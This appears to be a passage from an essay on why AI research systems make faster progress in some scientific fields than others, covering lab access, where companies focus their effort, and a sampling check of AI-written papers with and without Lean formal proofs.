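Another explanation is that AI systems lack laboratories. This is clearly part of the reason, since a model can run a proof checker itself but needs someone else to treat patients. But A-Lab had robots and still misidentified its products. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* mentions software that searches health records for people who could join a trial, which might shorten recruitment, but automation can't shorten a two-year follow-up.

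The third explanation, that AI companies have put more effort into some fields than others, is the hardest to rule out. They have concentrated on famous mathematical problems, and the economist Kevin Bryan, quoted by thezvi, thinks they should now put the same effort into medicine and batteries as fast as possible. Until someone does, nobody can say how much of the gap between fields would remain.

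OpenAI's release comes closest to a fair comparison of papers with and without formal proofs, because one model wrote all 722 manuscripts in one field. Other people could clearly rely on a result sooner when it had a formal proof. It is unknown whether the papers with Lean code were also right more often, and the model may have formalised the easier ones. By the standards of this subject, it would not take specialists long to read 60 randomly chosen papers without Lean code. If they found no fatal errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the papers without Lean code had one, assuming they would not miss such errors as Kempe's readers did.
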